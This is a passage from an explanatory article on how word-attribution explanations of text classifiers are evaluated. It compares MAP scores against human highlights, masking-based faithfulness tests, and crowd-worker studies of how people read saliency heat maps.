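The study then masked words in the film review sentences and news articles to test faithfulness. Masking the words the models had named lowered the probability of their answers at least as much as masking the words people had highlighted. Two gradient-based attribution methods did worse over the first few words masked.

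This comparison favours the self-explanations, though. The self-explanations had no ranking, so the researchers ordered their words by testing which ones caused the largest drop when masked. The attribution methods ranked words without using the results of this test. When the researchers masked the words from the self-explanations in random order, the drop was smaller.

The attributions often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the input. The model relies on these tokens for its internal processing, so the scores may be faithful, but no annotator would highlight them. Including them in an evaluation lowers MAP for a reason unrelated to how the method scores the text itself. In the forced labour articles, common function words also made up 34–39% of the most influential tokens in human highlights, compared with 12–25% of those from attributions. An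 attribution method that ranks these words low would lose AP even if it found the same phrases as the annotators.

### How people read a heat map

MAP scores the ranking that a method produces, but a reader may perceive a different ranking. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with each word shaded at random to indicate its supposed importance to a model. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model.

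Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But when the shading was equally dark, participants rated words as more important if they were longer, up to about eight letters, or in short sentences. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed their own view of the sentence with what the colours showed. One participant gave a full stop a 3 despite its red shading because they didn't see why punctuation would matter.

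The effects of word length also appeared in a study with German sentences and in one that used Integrated Gradients instead of random scores. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed them.

These distortions could make an explanation seem more plausible than it is. In the film review, the attribution method ranks "but" second and "acting" third, which gives an AP of 0.72. A reader who thinks "acting" is more important because it is the longer word perceives a ranking with an AP of 0.83. If the model has learned to rely on "but", this reader will miss the evidence of it.

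The strong effect of colour also matters because AP depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their size. Readers would probably interpret a heat map with a single dark red word quite differently from one with the same ranking but almost equal shading on every word.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 100 crowd workers and sentences from Wikipedia. With random shading, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important, because readers treat "New York" as a unit. A dark neighbour that was not part of the same phrase made a word seem less important by contrast. With SHAP scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but left and right neighbours had different effects. Jacovi and colleagues question whether single words are the right unit for explanations. AP has the same weakness, since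 it scores "New" and "York" separately.

### Guessing the answer from the top words

Other experiments test whether explanations help people with a task. Lu and colleagues replaced all but the top 5 to 40 words of a text with dots and asked crowd workers to guess its label. They used 100 film reviews and 100 news items, with a BERT classifier for each dataset. Five workers judged each case, and the majority answer counted.

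| Attribution method | Score on film reviews (%) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 82.3 |
| Plain gradient | 79.5 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 |
| Gradient times input | 52.1 |
| Random words | 42.9 |
| LIME | 39.0 |

The score is a weighted average of accuracy over the different numbers of words. Random words score below 50% because workers could also answer "I don't know". LIME's low score may be partly due to its settings, since Lu and colleagues used the software's defaults and Nguyen found that LIME improved steadily with more altered texts.

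The workers were guessing the correct label, not the model's output, so the experiment is closer to a test of plausibility, and one might expect its results to follow MAP. The 2020 benchmark also used film reviews and BERT, and three of its methods appear in the table. Of these, the plain gradient did best with the crowd workers, but gradient times input has a slightly higher MAP when its values are combined with the L2 norm (0.193 against 0.188). With the mean, the MAP of gradient times input falls to 0.118, below LIME's 0.127, although LIME did worse with the workers. LIME also beat random ranking on MAP but not with the workers. Three methods, run with different settings on different reviews, are not enough to estimate a relationship between MAP and the workers' results.

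Nguyen showed crowd workers the full text with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked them to guess the model's output, including when the model was wrong. Their results correlated moderately with deletion tests. In one negative review, words such as "funniest" and "hilarious" misled the model into predicting a positive label. Highlighting those words helps a reader guess that prediction. An annotator explaining the correct label would be more likely to mark "disappointment", so an explanation with a high AP would lead the reader to guess the model's output incorrectly.

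The same problem limits what MAP can show about users' understanding in general. If a model is right on 90% of texts, people who ignore the explanation and label every text correctly will correctly predict the model's output 90% of the time. Explanations that always point to the reasons for the correct label can't improve that accuracy. To do better, people need explanations that show when the model will be wrong, and those explanations will often disagree with the human highlights.

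To compare human ratings of explanations with automatic measures, *Disagreeing Rationales* asked five people to rate the highlighted words in 40 posts for plausibility, faithfulness and clarity. Their ratings often differed, and the paper reports no correlation between the ratings and AUPRC. For one post, four of the five gave the highest rating for faithfulness, although they had seen only the text, the predicted label and the highlighted words, and so could not know whether the model had used those words.

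The evidence that a higher MAP helps users is therefore indirect. Nguyen compared people's guesses with deletion tests instead of MAP, even though the film reviews came from a collection with human highlights. Lu and colleagues report that their results differ from those of existing automated evaluations. To test the link directly, researchers could show people explanations with different AP for the same predictions. They could then check, separately for right and wrong predictions, whether AP predicts how well people guess the model's output.

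### Plausibility as a goal in its own right

Some researchers value plausibility even if it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Lu and colleagues argue that people should ultimately decide whether an explanation is interpretable, because a high score on an automated test doesn't mean that anyone can understand it. For example, an explanation that mostly highlights the formatting token at the start of the input may be accurate, but it wouldn't help a moderator decide whether to remove a post.

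The study of self-explanations endorses the opposing view, that a good explanation should reflect what the model has learned even if people find it strange. The experiments on heat maps strengthen this case. Readers already tend to see the words they consider important, so an explanation chosen for its plausibility reinforces assumptions about the model that may need correcting.

The two sides partly mean different things by plausibility. An explanation can be easy to understand without matching the annotators' reasons. If a heat map clearly shows that a model classified a review by an actor's name, a reader will understand it at once, but its MAP will be low. Someone who wants explanations that people can understand has reason to use whole phrases, leave out formatting tokens and test the display on readers, but not necessarily to maximize MAP.

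It also isn't clear that people prefer explanations like those an annotator would give. The study of self-explanations cites earlier work in which people did not necessarily prefer written explanations from humans to those from language models. If the same is true of highlighted words, MAP may be an imperfect measure even of how convincing an explanation is.
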